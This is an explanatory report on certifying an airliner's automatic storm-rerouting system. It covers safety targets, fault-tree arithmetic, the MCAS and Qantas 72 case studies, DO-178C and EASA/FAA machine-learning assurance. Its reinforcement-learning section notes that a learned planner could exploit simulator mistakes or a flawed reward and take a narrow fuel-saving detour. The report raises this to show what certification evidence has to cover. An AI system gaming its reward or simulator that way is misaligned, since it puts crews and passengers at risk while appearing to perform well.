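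Controllers' objections to automatic emergency systems apply more strongly to everyday self-separation. IFATCA argues that controllers can't learn to anticipate many systems that each behave differently, and shouldn't be held accountable when one of those systems causes a loss of separation. In mixed traffic, a controller might clear an ordinary airliner to a new level just as a self-separating aircraft began to cross that level. The self-separating aircraft could give way if it received the clearance too, but controllers still give most clearances by voice to a single crew.

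Supporters of self-separation can cite Überlingen as a collision in which one overloaded controller failed and the two aircraft's systems had already agreed on a solution, while controllers can cite it as one in which two authorities gave different orders at once. Both readings favour a clear boundary between traffic that controllers separate and traffic that separates itself. New air taxi routes could have such a boundary from the start. It would be much harder to create in the cruise airspace that the example flight shares with hundreds of other airliners, so for the foreseeable future that flight's rerouting system will need to request clearance from controllers.

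## Setting the safety target and testing the design against it

A clearance doesn't protect the example flight if the rerouting system has calculated the climb from a wrong position. Before a regulator approves the system, the manufacturer has to list the ways it could fail, grade the harm each failure could do and show that the worst failures are rare enough. Section 25.1309 sets this requirement for airliners, in closely matching American (14 CFR) and European (CS-25) versions.

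### One in a billion per flight hour

Section 25.1309 deals with failure conditions. A failure condition is the effect of a fault on the aircraft and the people in it, whatever the cause. If a broken wire and a software mistake would each make the aircraft climb without a command, they lead to the same failure condition. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that goes with the rule, gives a limit for each grade of severity:

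| Grade | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work; perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too busy or distressed to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

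The limits are approximate. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a calculated result up to about three times the figure in the table.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to do better, so all its catastrophic failure conditions together had to occur less than once per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and says the figures are not targets for the accident rate.

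Besides having a low calculated probability of catastrophic failure, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure happens.

Separate limits apply to hidden faults. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule change that took effect that September, earlier US rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft in which one fault could stay unnoticed until another made it deadly. The new limits apply when two failures would together be catastrophic and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is already present must be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the other failure must occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. EASA had changed its rule in 2020.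 A manufacturer that adds a rerouting system to an older airliner may still work to an earlier version of the rules, depending on how regulators first certified the aircraft and how large the change is.

### Lower limits for small aircraft

The limits for most small aircraft are less strict. FAA guidance from 2011 sorts them into four classes by weight and engine type. For a piston single of up to 6,000 pounds, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a million hours. It is one in 10 million for a piston twin or a single-engine turbine aircraft of the same weight, and one in 100 million for most heavier types. Commuter aircraft, the largest class, have the same limit as airliners. The FAA has since replaced its detailed rules for small aircraft with broader ones, but industry standards keep a similar scale.

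The reasoning is similar to that used for Concorde, but the starting figures are different. Small single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours flown in poor visibility. The FAA attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems and assumed ten catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100. Its 2025 automation framework keeps the principle that the rigour of the evidence should match the risk people accept for that kind of flying. A stricter standard could also make useful safety equipment too expensive for the owners who need it most.

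The argument works well for equipment that endangers only the aircraft carrying it, but less well for rerouting, because a light aircraft that climbs in error could hit an airliner whose passengers never accepted the lower standard. The assessment should apply the airliner limit to wrong climbs by small aircraft that share airspace with airliners.

### Analysing the design

Manufacturers normally follow two guides from SAE International, an engineering standards body. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft systems, and ARP4761A covers the methods for analysing their safety. The work runs roughly like this:

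1. Engineers list what the system does and ask what would happen if each function stopped, acted late, acted when it shouldn't or gave a wrong answer. They grade each effect.
2. For each serious failure condition, they draw a fault tree, which works down from the effect to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Each branch gets a share of the allowed probability.
3. They decide how rigorously to develop each part.
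4. They look for common causes, which could defeat several parts at once.
5. When the design is finished, they repeat the analysis with real failure rates and test results.

Engineers can measure how often hardware wears out or breaks, but they can't do the same for a software mistake, which is present in every copy from the first day and does harm whenever certain inputs trigger it. They also can't test every combination of inputs in a complex system. Regulators therefore ask for a more disciplined development process where a failure would have worse effects. The guides call this development assurance and grade it from level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety.

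ARP4754B allows lower levels when a failure condition can occur only if two independent functions both fail. For a catastrophic failure condition, the manufacturer can develop both functions to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C. In a rerouting system, a complicated planner could be level C, but only if a small runtime monitor, a separate function that blocks unsafe routes, reached level A and was independent of the planner.

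To check independence, engineers look at where equipment sits, since one leak could soak two computers in the same bay. They also consider outside events such as fire, lightning and bird strikes, and look for shared weaknesses, such as a sensor that feeds both functions or a mistake in a requirement that both teams followed. The current edition of ARP4754 added a method for tracing how one fault spreads through connected systems and put more emphasis on unintended behaviour, according to DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B*. Both changes matter for rerouting, because a wrong position can make the route, the fuel prediction and the traffic check all wrong.

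### No reroute, a late reroute and a wrong one

A complicated system can have only a few ways to fail. The FAA's example is equipment that predicts wind shear (a sudden change in the wind). This equipment can raise a false alarm, mislead the crew or stop predicting. Similarly, a rerouting system can fail to find a route, find one too late or give a wrong route that looks right.

#### No reroute

If the system stops working and alerts the crew, the pilots plan the detour themselves. This is probably a minor failure condition, which the FAA says may involve a slight increase in crew workload, such as a routine change to the flight plan.

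A silent failure is worse because the example flight would cross the storm 3,000 feet above the tops, where turbulence could injure anyone not strapped in. This failure would probably be classified as major if two pilots were watching the weather radar, but it could be hazardous if the approval allowed them to stop watching for storms. The FAA treats the loss of a failure alert as major in its own right unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

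#### A late reroute

The harm from a late reroute grows with the delay. The example aircraft must begin a 30-degree turn within 208 seconds to pass 20 miles from the storm. If it turns after four minutes, it passes about 18 miles away, a slight loss of margin. If it turns after five minutes, it passes about 14 miles away, and after six, less than 11. By then it is also running out of time to complete the climb. A manufacturer could reasonably grade a delay of half a minute past the limit as minor and one of two minutes or more as major.

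#### A wrong reroute that looks right

Pilots are least likely to catch a wrong route that looks plausible, because the display they would check it against may use the same bad data. Suppose the system proposes the climb from flight level 350 to 370 and shows an oncoming aircraft at level 360 as 35 miles away, just far enough away for the climb to be safe. If the aircraft is really 15 miles away, the two will close that gap in one minute, just as the climbing aircraft reaches level 360. Traffic data 80 seconds old would cause this error.

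That failure condition is catastrophic. A wrong route that took the aircraft too close to the storm would more likely be hazardous, so the assessment should list the two separately.

### Calculating the risk of a wrong climb

Take a version of the system that starts the climb itself. The figures are invented, and they give no credit to the controller, the pilots or TCAS. Suppose that the planner produces a wrong climb once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), the runtime monitor misses one wrong climb in 1,000 (10⁻³), and another aircraft is in the way 2% of the time (2 × 10⁻²). If the three are independent, the chance of a collision course is

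10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ × (2 × 10⁻²) = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

This is a fifth of the one-in-a-billion limit (10⁻⁹), so the design appears to pass.

But suppose the planner and the monitor get the aircraft's position from the same source, which gives a wrong position without warning once in a million hours (10⁻⁶). The planner then chooses a bad climb, and the monitor checks it against the same wrong position and lets it through. The monitor's 10⁻³ drops out of the calculation:

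10⁻⁶ × (2 × 10⁻²) = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

The result is 20 times the limit and 100 times the risk from the planner and monitor failing independently. The position source is ten times as reliable as the planner, but it accounts for nearly all the risk, and a better monitor wouldn't reduce that risk.

One remedy is to add a second position source that works differently from the first, such as inertial sensors or ground radio beacons alongside satellite navigation. If comparing the two missed only one wrong position in 100, this part of the risk would fall to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the total to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is under the limit.

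A more reliable single source would probably not satisfy the FAA, even if it gave only one wrong position in 20 million hours and so brought the result down to 10⁻⁹. A single failure would still cause a catastrophe whenever another aircraft was in the way. The FAA generally rejects designs in which one failure combined with an ordinary operating condition would be catastrophic, and traffic at the next level is such a condition.

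The 2% is also open to challenge. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for some conditions, such as strong crosswinds and cargo fires, but not for conflicting traffic, so the manufacturer would have to justify its figure with good data or assume that an aircraft is always in the way. On that assumption, even separate failures of the planner and the monitor give 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit.

An average over all flying would be too low, because storms push aircraft into the same gaps and levels, so traffic is heaviest when the system is most likely to act. If another aircraft were in the way 20% of the time near storms, the planner and monitor failures would give 2 × 10⁻⁹. The manufacturer couldn't lower this figure on the grounds that most flights meet no storm, because the FAA wants a risk that arises only in certain operations to be assessed under those conditions.

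The monitor's 10⁻³ may also depend on how often mechanics check it. If the monitor can fail silently once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed stays below 1 in 1,000. With a check every 1,000 hours, that chance could reach 1 in 100, and the risk of a wrong climb would rise to 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Such estimates can be far from reality, as they were for Boeing's 787. Boeing had predicted that the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two did so within ten days in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. After investigating, the NTSB asked the FAA to make sure manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions and data behind assessments of new technology. The FAA responded to that recommendation in its 2024 guidance.

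### Three billion hours without a failure

A manufacturer might hope to avoid these arguments by flying the system until its safety was obvious. If a failure occurs at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

*T* = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

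A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 820 years to fly the required hours. If the system failed once during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. Any significant change to the software would weaken the evidence already collected, because the new version might fail differently.

Existing trials are far too small to show that a design meets the safety target. NASA's route planner flew on 119 Alaska Airlines flights in its main evaluation. Even if it had proposed nothing dangerous on any of them, that would show with 95% confidence only that it makes dangerous proposals on fewer than about one flight in 40.

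Simulation can supply far more test hours, and it lets engineers repeat rare events, such as meeting an oncoming aircraft at the wrong moment. But it covers only the faults and traffic that someone thought to include. For example, a simulation that gave the planner and monitor perfect position data would not reveal the danger of both relying on the same source.

Testing is more useful for the separate parts. About 3,000 independent test cases without a miss would support the monitor's figure of 1 in 1,000, and 300,000 hours without a failure would support the planner's 1 in 100,000. The safety assessment then multiplies the two figures to get one too small for any test to confirm, so only an argument about the design can justify the multiplication.

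### MCAS, an assessment that failed

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) passed a safety assessment under these rules and then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them farther forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings produced extra lift that made the nose easier to raise. Certification rules require that the pilot has to pull harder as the aircraft approaches a stall. MCAS restored this increase in force by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It operated only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

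#### More authority and one sensor

In the original design, MCAS acted only when the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were both high, as in a very tight turn at speed. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing removed the load condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. If a pilot corrected the tail's position using the trim switches on the control column, MCAS would move the tail again five seconds after the pilot released the switches, provided the angle of attack still appeared too high. If the pilot had corrected only part of the last movement, the next one added to the remainder.

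The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, and it kept that grade after increasing the system's authority. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so relying on one sensor was acceptable under that grade.

#### The assumed pilot

The grade depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and begin to counter it within about four seconds, first with the column and trim switches and then, if necessary, by cutting electric power to the tail. US congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

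Boeing's engineers had tested the assumption by moving the tail in a simulator, but they did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. The NTSB found that the test pilots therefore never faced the failure's other effects. In the real aircraft, the failure would also shake the control column to warn of a stall and bring up warnings about airspeed and altitude.

Airline pilots knew even less, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. Boeing later faced a criminal charge over what it had told the FAA about the system's expansion. The company had intended all MAX aircraft to alert the crew when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display.

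#### Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches to turn off the electric stabilizer trim. They landed safely in Jakarta, but their written report didn't mention the switches.

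The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing and the FAA reminded crews how to cut power to the tail, and the MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

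On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew cut the power to the tail, as the FAA had advised, but the force of the air at that speed kept them from turning the manual trim wheel. They evidently restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report should have said more about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off thrust. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't justify the safety assessment, which had relied on ordinary crews to handle the failure well.

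#### The changes

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020 with revised software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once for each genuine rise in the angle of attack, and it can't move the tail too far for the pilots to raise the nose with the column alone. The disagreement alert works on every aircraft, and pilots practise the failure in a simulator.

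Congress also changed the certification process. Following a 2020 law, the FAA now emphasises in its guidance that manufacturers must document failure modes and the time pilots need to respond. It also tells them to verify that pilots will recognise each alert and have a reasonable chance of acting in time, and to consider what happens if the pilots act late or not at all.

The guidance still treats pilots differently from equipment. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If specialists find an alert recognisable and the workload acceptable, the manufacturer may assume that the crew responds correctly. This assumption is simple to apply, but it can give a pilot who succeeds nine times in ten the same credit as one who almost never fails. In its automation framework, the FAA acknowledges that traditional methods for assessing failures leave out the range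 of pilot behaviour.

For the rerouting system, testers should feed a wrong position into a full simulator, with all the alerts it would cause, and see whether pilots who aren't expecting trouble reject the climb. The manufacturer should repeat the assessment whenever it gives the system more authority. Raising the permitted climb from 2,000 to 4,000 feet would take the example aircraft through or into four levels where it might meet traffic, instead of two, and roughly double the chance of a conflict.

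### Qantas Flight 72

More sensors don't help if the software combines their readings badly. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending occasional false values. The unit had apparently labelled altitudes as angles of attack, so the flight control computers received angles of about 50 degrees.

To filter out false readings, the computers ignored a reading that jumped and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second false reading was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the software accepted it. The computers then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and less than three minutes later it dropped another 400. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were hurt,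 12 of them seriously.

Australian investigators found that the safety assessment for the flight control system had not identified this pattern of false readings, and Airbus rewrote the filter. The investigators could not establish what had set off the fault in the data unit. The event was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. One event is too few to measure a rate, but it is consistent with the limit for a hazardous failure condition, which allows nearly three in that time. The aircraft may therefore have met its numerical target despite a serious design mistake.

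A filter for sudden jumps would protect the rerouting system from only some position faults. At 450 knots, the example aircraft moves an eighth of a mile each second, so the software can safely reject a position that jumps 5 miles. But an error that grows by a tenth of a mile each minute would pass the filter, and after an hour the position would be 6 miles wrong, which is more than the horizontal separation minimum.

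### The A320 altitude loss of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in cruise without a command. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people were injured, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. The crew diverted to Tampa.

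Suspicion fell on one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. BEA's notice suggests that the event happened as control passed from one ELAC to the other. The maintenance record in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* attributes the event to the second ELAC, which mechanics replaced.

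Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. On 28 November it told airlines to correct the affected aircraft before their next routine flight. Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) reports that the instruction covered about half the A320 family worldwide, and that airlines could fix roughly two-thirds of them by returning to an earlier software version. Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320 after plane has sudden altitude* reports that American Airlines expected the work to take about two hours on many of its aircraft. Within days, airlines had fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft left to modify, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

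The JetBlue event was probably a major failure condition, judging by its injuries. EASA acted on the worst the same fault could do, which was to move the elevators far enough to exceed the strength of the airframe. An assessment likewise has to grade the worst realistic effect, even if the first occurrence turns out to be mild.

Although the correction came quickly, experts dispute whether the cause was radiation or the switch between computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Both could have contributed, if radiation corrupted the data and the software failed to contain the error during the switch. In a directive proposed in 2026, EASA still described the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

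Airlines could correct most of the aircraft quickly because they had an earlier version of the software to reinstall. A new rerouting system would have no earlier version, so its manufacturer would need another way to make the whole fleet safe overnight, such as a setting that limits the system to giving advice.

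## Producing evidence for the software, including parts that learn

The safety assessment gives each part of the rerouting system a development assurance level from A, the strictest, to E, and the software team must produce the evidence for that level. For conventional software, the requirements come from DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes DO-178C as the main document that the FAA, EASA and Transport Canada use to approve software in commercial aircraft. But DO-178C assumes that engineers write the program, and some parts of a rerouting system may work better if a computer learns them from data.

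### From a requirement to tested code

Take the storm margin in the specification. Under DO-178C, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers write a high-level requirement, such as "reject any route within 20 miles of a storm unless it is at least 5,000 feet above the tops".
2. They break it into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, which cover, for example, what happens if the height of the tops is missing.
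3. They write the code and record which requirement each piece carries out. Reviewers check this record in both directions. A requirement with no code is a missing function, and code with no requirement is a function nobody asked for.
4. They write tests from the requirements, including tests with bad inputs. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures and degraded sensor data among the conditions they have to evaluate.
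5. They measure how much of the code those tests exercised. This measure is structural coverage.

The coverage rules get stricter with the level. Suppose the program accepts a route if it is high enough above the storm or far enough to the side, and also clear of traffic:

| Level | Objectives in DO-178C | Structural coverage | Fewest tests for this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Each condition changes the result by itself | 4 |
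| B | 69 | The decision comes out both ways | 2 |
| C | 62 | Every statement runs | 1 or 2 |
| D | 26 | None | No minimum |

Three of the four level A tests use a route clear of traffic, which is high in the first test, distant in the second and neither in the third. The fourth test uses a high route with traffic in the way, and it would fail if the programmer had forgotten the traffic condition.

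Test coverage is mainly a way to find code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. If the tests never run part of the program, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

### Why a trained model doesn't fit

Conventional software predicts a climb by looking up the aircraft's weight, its altitude and the air temperature in performance tables. A neural network could replace these tables. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this through several layers. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a large set of recorded climbs.

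In a neural network, no single parameter implements a requirement, so developers can't trace a requirement to code inside the network. Structural coverage also loses its value, because every input passes through the same multiplications. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can reach 100% coverage. Collins Aerospace adds in slides from 2023 that coverage can't reveal missing requirements or insufficient data. The FAA accepts in a research plan that low-level traceability and repeatable testing are not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies.

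Missing data can be as dangerous as a programming mistake, even when every line of code works as tested. Suppose nearly all the recorded climbs came from lightly loaded aircraft, and the network predicts 1,000 feet a minute for the example flight, which can manage only 500. An oncoming aircraft at flight level 360 is 40 miles away. At the predicted rate, 35 miles would be enough, so the system proposes the climb. The two aircraft pass 2 minutes 40 seconds later, with the climbing one only about 330 feet above the other.

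The difficulty with AI systems is that their failures are hard to foresee, though people often describe it as randomness. *WG-114*, the page of EUROCAE's AI working group, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, quoted in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), replies that Collins freezes a network after training, so the same input always gives the same output. Ford is right about such networks, but a frozen network can still repeat the same mistake indefinitely, and two nearly identical inputs can give quite different outputs. Freezing helps investigators by making a failure repeatable, but it doesn't make the failure easier to foresee.

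### Which parts need to learn

Most of a rerouting system has little use for learning:

| Part | Conventional method | Case for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, terrain and fuel checks | Geometry and arithmetic | None |
| Route search | Generate routes and compare them | Weak, unless the onboard computer is too slow |
| Climb and fuel prediction | Performance tables | Moderate, if the tables are missing or inaccurate |
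| Storm forecast | Project the storm's present movement | Strong, because storms grow and decay |
| Understanding a controller's speech | Fixed phrases | Strong |
| Seeing other aircraft with a camera | Hand-written image rules | Strong |

Developers of much more ambitious aircraft also use machine learning selectively. On the conference panel that Evans reports on, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, said that only three functions in the company's autonomy software use it: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Another panellist, Jon Damush of uAvionix, described flying more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a camera system that detects traffic. Conventional code can't easily match learning at this task, because nobody could write rules for every way an aircraft might look against cloud.

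A network can also replace a calculation that is too slow, or a table that is too large, for the aircraft's computer. Engineers already have correct answers to compare its output with, so the evidence is much easier to produce.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA uses learning assurance in place of the missing traces. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required and copes with new inputs. EASA set out the method in Issue 02 of its concept paper. On 10 November 2025, it published a first proposal for formal specifications, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the NPA covers supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and unsupervised learning,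 in which the software looks for patterns by itself. The proposal applies to Levels 1 and 2, where a human keeps oversight.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design going down one side and testing up the other. For software that learns, EASA adds a second V for the data and training, which makes a W.

#### The domain and the data

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned part. The rerouting system might be approved for every weight at which the airliner can fly, while its climb predictor has training data only up to 65 tonnes. At 70 tonnes, the example aircraft would be inside the system's domain but outside the predictor's. The system should detect this and go back to the performance tables. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German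 Aerospace Center, proposes a method for defining both domains, because EASA gives developers no further guidance.

Setting limits on each input does not ensure that the data covers every combination of inputs. The data might include heavy aircraft and warm air but no heavy aircraft in warm air, which is when climbs are slowest. Dividing weight, altitude, temperature and speed into ten bands each gives 10,000 combinations. A hundred thousand recorded climbs would average ten per combination, but most would fall in the ordinary combinations, and some combinations would have none.

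EASA wants data that are complete and representative, but these aims can conflict. A representative set has the same mix of conditions as real flying, so it contains few climbs beside thunderstorms. A rerouting system will make many of its climbs there, perhaps with the engine anti-icing on, which reduces the available thrust. The developers therefore need to collect extra data from those conditions and calculate results for them separately.

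Developers must use separate data for training, tuning and final testing. Otherwise the test may show only that the network can reproduce climbs from the data used to develop it. They must also document the exact data and settings that produced each version of the model.

#### Performance on new flights

Good results on recorded climbs don't guarantee good predictions on the next one. EASA's concept paper asks for a measurable limit on the difference, which it calls a generalisation bound. One simple version, from a result in statistics known as Hoeffding's inequality, is

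true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) ÷ 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of independent test climbs and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Suppose the predictor misses its tolerance on 50 of 10,000 test climbs, or 0.5%. With *δ* at 5%, the second term is 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate is at most about 1.7%. If only 100 of the test climbs took place near storms, the second term for those climbs is 12 points, and the developers know very little about the cases that matter most.

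The formula also assumes that future climbs resemble the test climbs, so the bound no longer applies if the airline fits new engines. Even a well-tested predictor needs a margin around its output, because 1.7% is far higher than the rates in a safety assessment. The software could assume, for example, that the aircraft will climb at only 70% of the predicted rate.

A separate requirement is that the network be robust, meaning that small errors in an input should not cause large changes in the output. Developers have to test it in unusual conditions as well as ordinary ones. They must also show that it behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as on the machine that trained it, which probably had different processors and more precise arithmetic.

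#### Explanations and human oversight

EASA asks for two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need to work out why a model gave a particular output, and EASA expects the system to record data for that purpose. Pilots need a shorter explanation, in time to use it. For the detour, "storm growing south, 20-mile margin lost in 9 minutes" would be useful. A coloured map of the radar pixels that most affected the network's output might help an engineer, but a pilot with three and a half minutes to decide has no time to interpret it.

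EASA writes in its September paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. Pilots in simulators have often missed changes shown on a display, so a manufacturer should get no credit for an explanation that the crew never reads.

#### Limits on criticality

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will initially accept only applications whose learned parts contain no items at level A or B, the most critical levels. EASA also will not lower the level of a learned part merely because it belongs to a larger system.

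A learned planner at level C, checked by a level A monitor, would still fit within those limits. The safety case would then depend mostly on the monitor, and the manufacturer would gain little by arguing about the network.

#### Reinforcement learning and Level 3

The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper extends the scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August 2026 and describes it as the last concept paper in its current plan.

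In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the most reward. There is no set of right answers to inspect, so the evidence has to cover the simulator and the reward as well as the finished model. A planner that learned from the first draft's cost formula would learn to take the narrow detour to save fuel, and better training would only make it do so more consistently. The software can also learn behavior that works only because of mistakes in the simulator. If simulated storms never spread sideways, training won't reward the software for leaving room for one that does.

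Symbolic AI uses written rules and logic that people can inspect. According to EASA's Issue 02, aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards these methods. EASA defines AI broadly enough that a planner with no learned parts might count as AI, so its manufacturer should ask early which guidance applies.

The earlier guidance relied in large part on a person being present and able to intervene, and Level 3 removes that safeguard. The evidence for the software would have to cover situations that the manufacturer could previously leave to the crew, such as a radar image that looks wrong. EASA's suggested questions for authorities include who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but EASA does not answer that question.

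### The AI Act and the missing second proposal

The EU's AI Act applies its requirements for high-risk AI to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EASA proposed specifications in NPA 2025-07 in response to them, and hopes to use the specifications in other parts of aviation later.

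Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* describes the NPA as the first half of a two-stage proposal. The second half would write the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work list the rules on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic services, drone airspace and aerodromes, among others. Aviación al Día reported that EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026. EASA's list of recent work for the September conference includes only the first, so the second had apparently not come out by then. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives 2027 as the end of the present phase of EASA's plan, which leaves some room for delay.

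Until the rules are final, a manufacturer negotiates with EASA project by project. EASA can set special conditions based on the concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals under this arrangement by the end of 2025. EASA's September paper mentions none, but it is a policy paper and might have left them out.

### The FAA's incremental approach

The FAA started from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, keeps the existing certification process and adds new methods only where the old ones clearly fail. The first approvals would cover "learned" systems, which stay fixed after delivery, but not "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The FAA would begin with advisory functions at level D and gain experience from lower-risk operations, such as drone and cargo flights.

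When an applicant proposes something the rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in an issue paper. This produces a decision about a real product sooner than a general standard would. But each issue paper applies to only one case, so the next applicant may not know what evidence the last one had to provide.

The two agencies also look for evidence in different places. EASA asks about each stage of the learning process. The FAA is more interested in the finished model, and in meetings with industry it has described six properties that applicants should measure. For the climb predictor, they would have to show:

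- how closely its predictions match the recorded climbs (precision)
- what it does inside and outside its design domain (behaviour)
- how large its errors will be on new flights (expected error)
- how confident they are in that estimate (level of confidence)
- how much the prediction changes if, say, the aircraft's weight is wrong by a tonne (sensitivity)
- whether the data cover all valid inputs (data completeness)

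The FAA's list is closer to what a passenger would care about, because a well-documented process can still produce a bad model. But measurements depend on the test data. If both the training and test sets lack heavy aircraft, the first five results may look excellent. Only the sixth would show that they were missing, and checking it means looking at where the data came from, which is EASA's approach.

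### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

A common standard would spare manufacturers from preparing two sets of evidence. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee, with regulators among its members, to write such a standard, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It is meant to sit between ARP4754B, the guide for whole aircraft systems, and DO-178C, which would still govern the code that runs the trained model.

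The standard isn't finished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which presented the seventh draft to an FAA meeting, gave a publication target of June 2026. A first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and promises the supporting information and worked examples by the end of June 2027.

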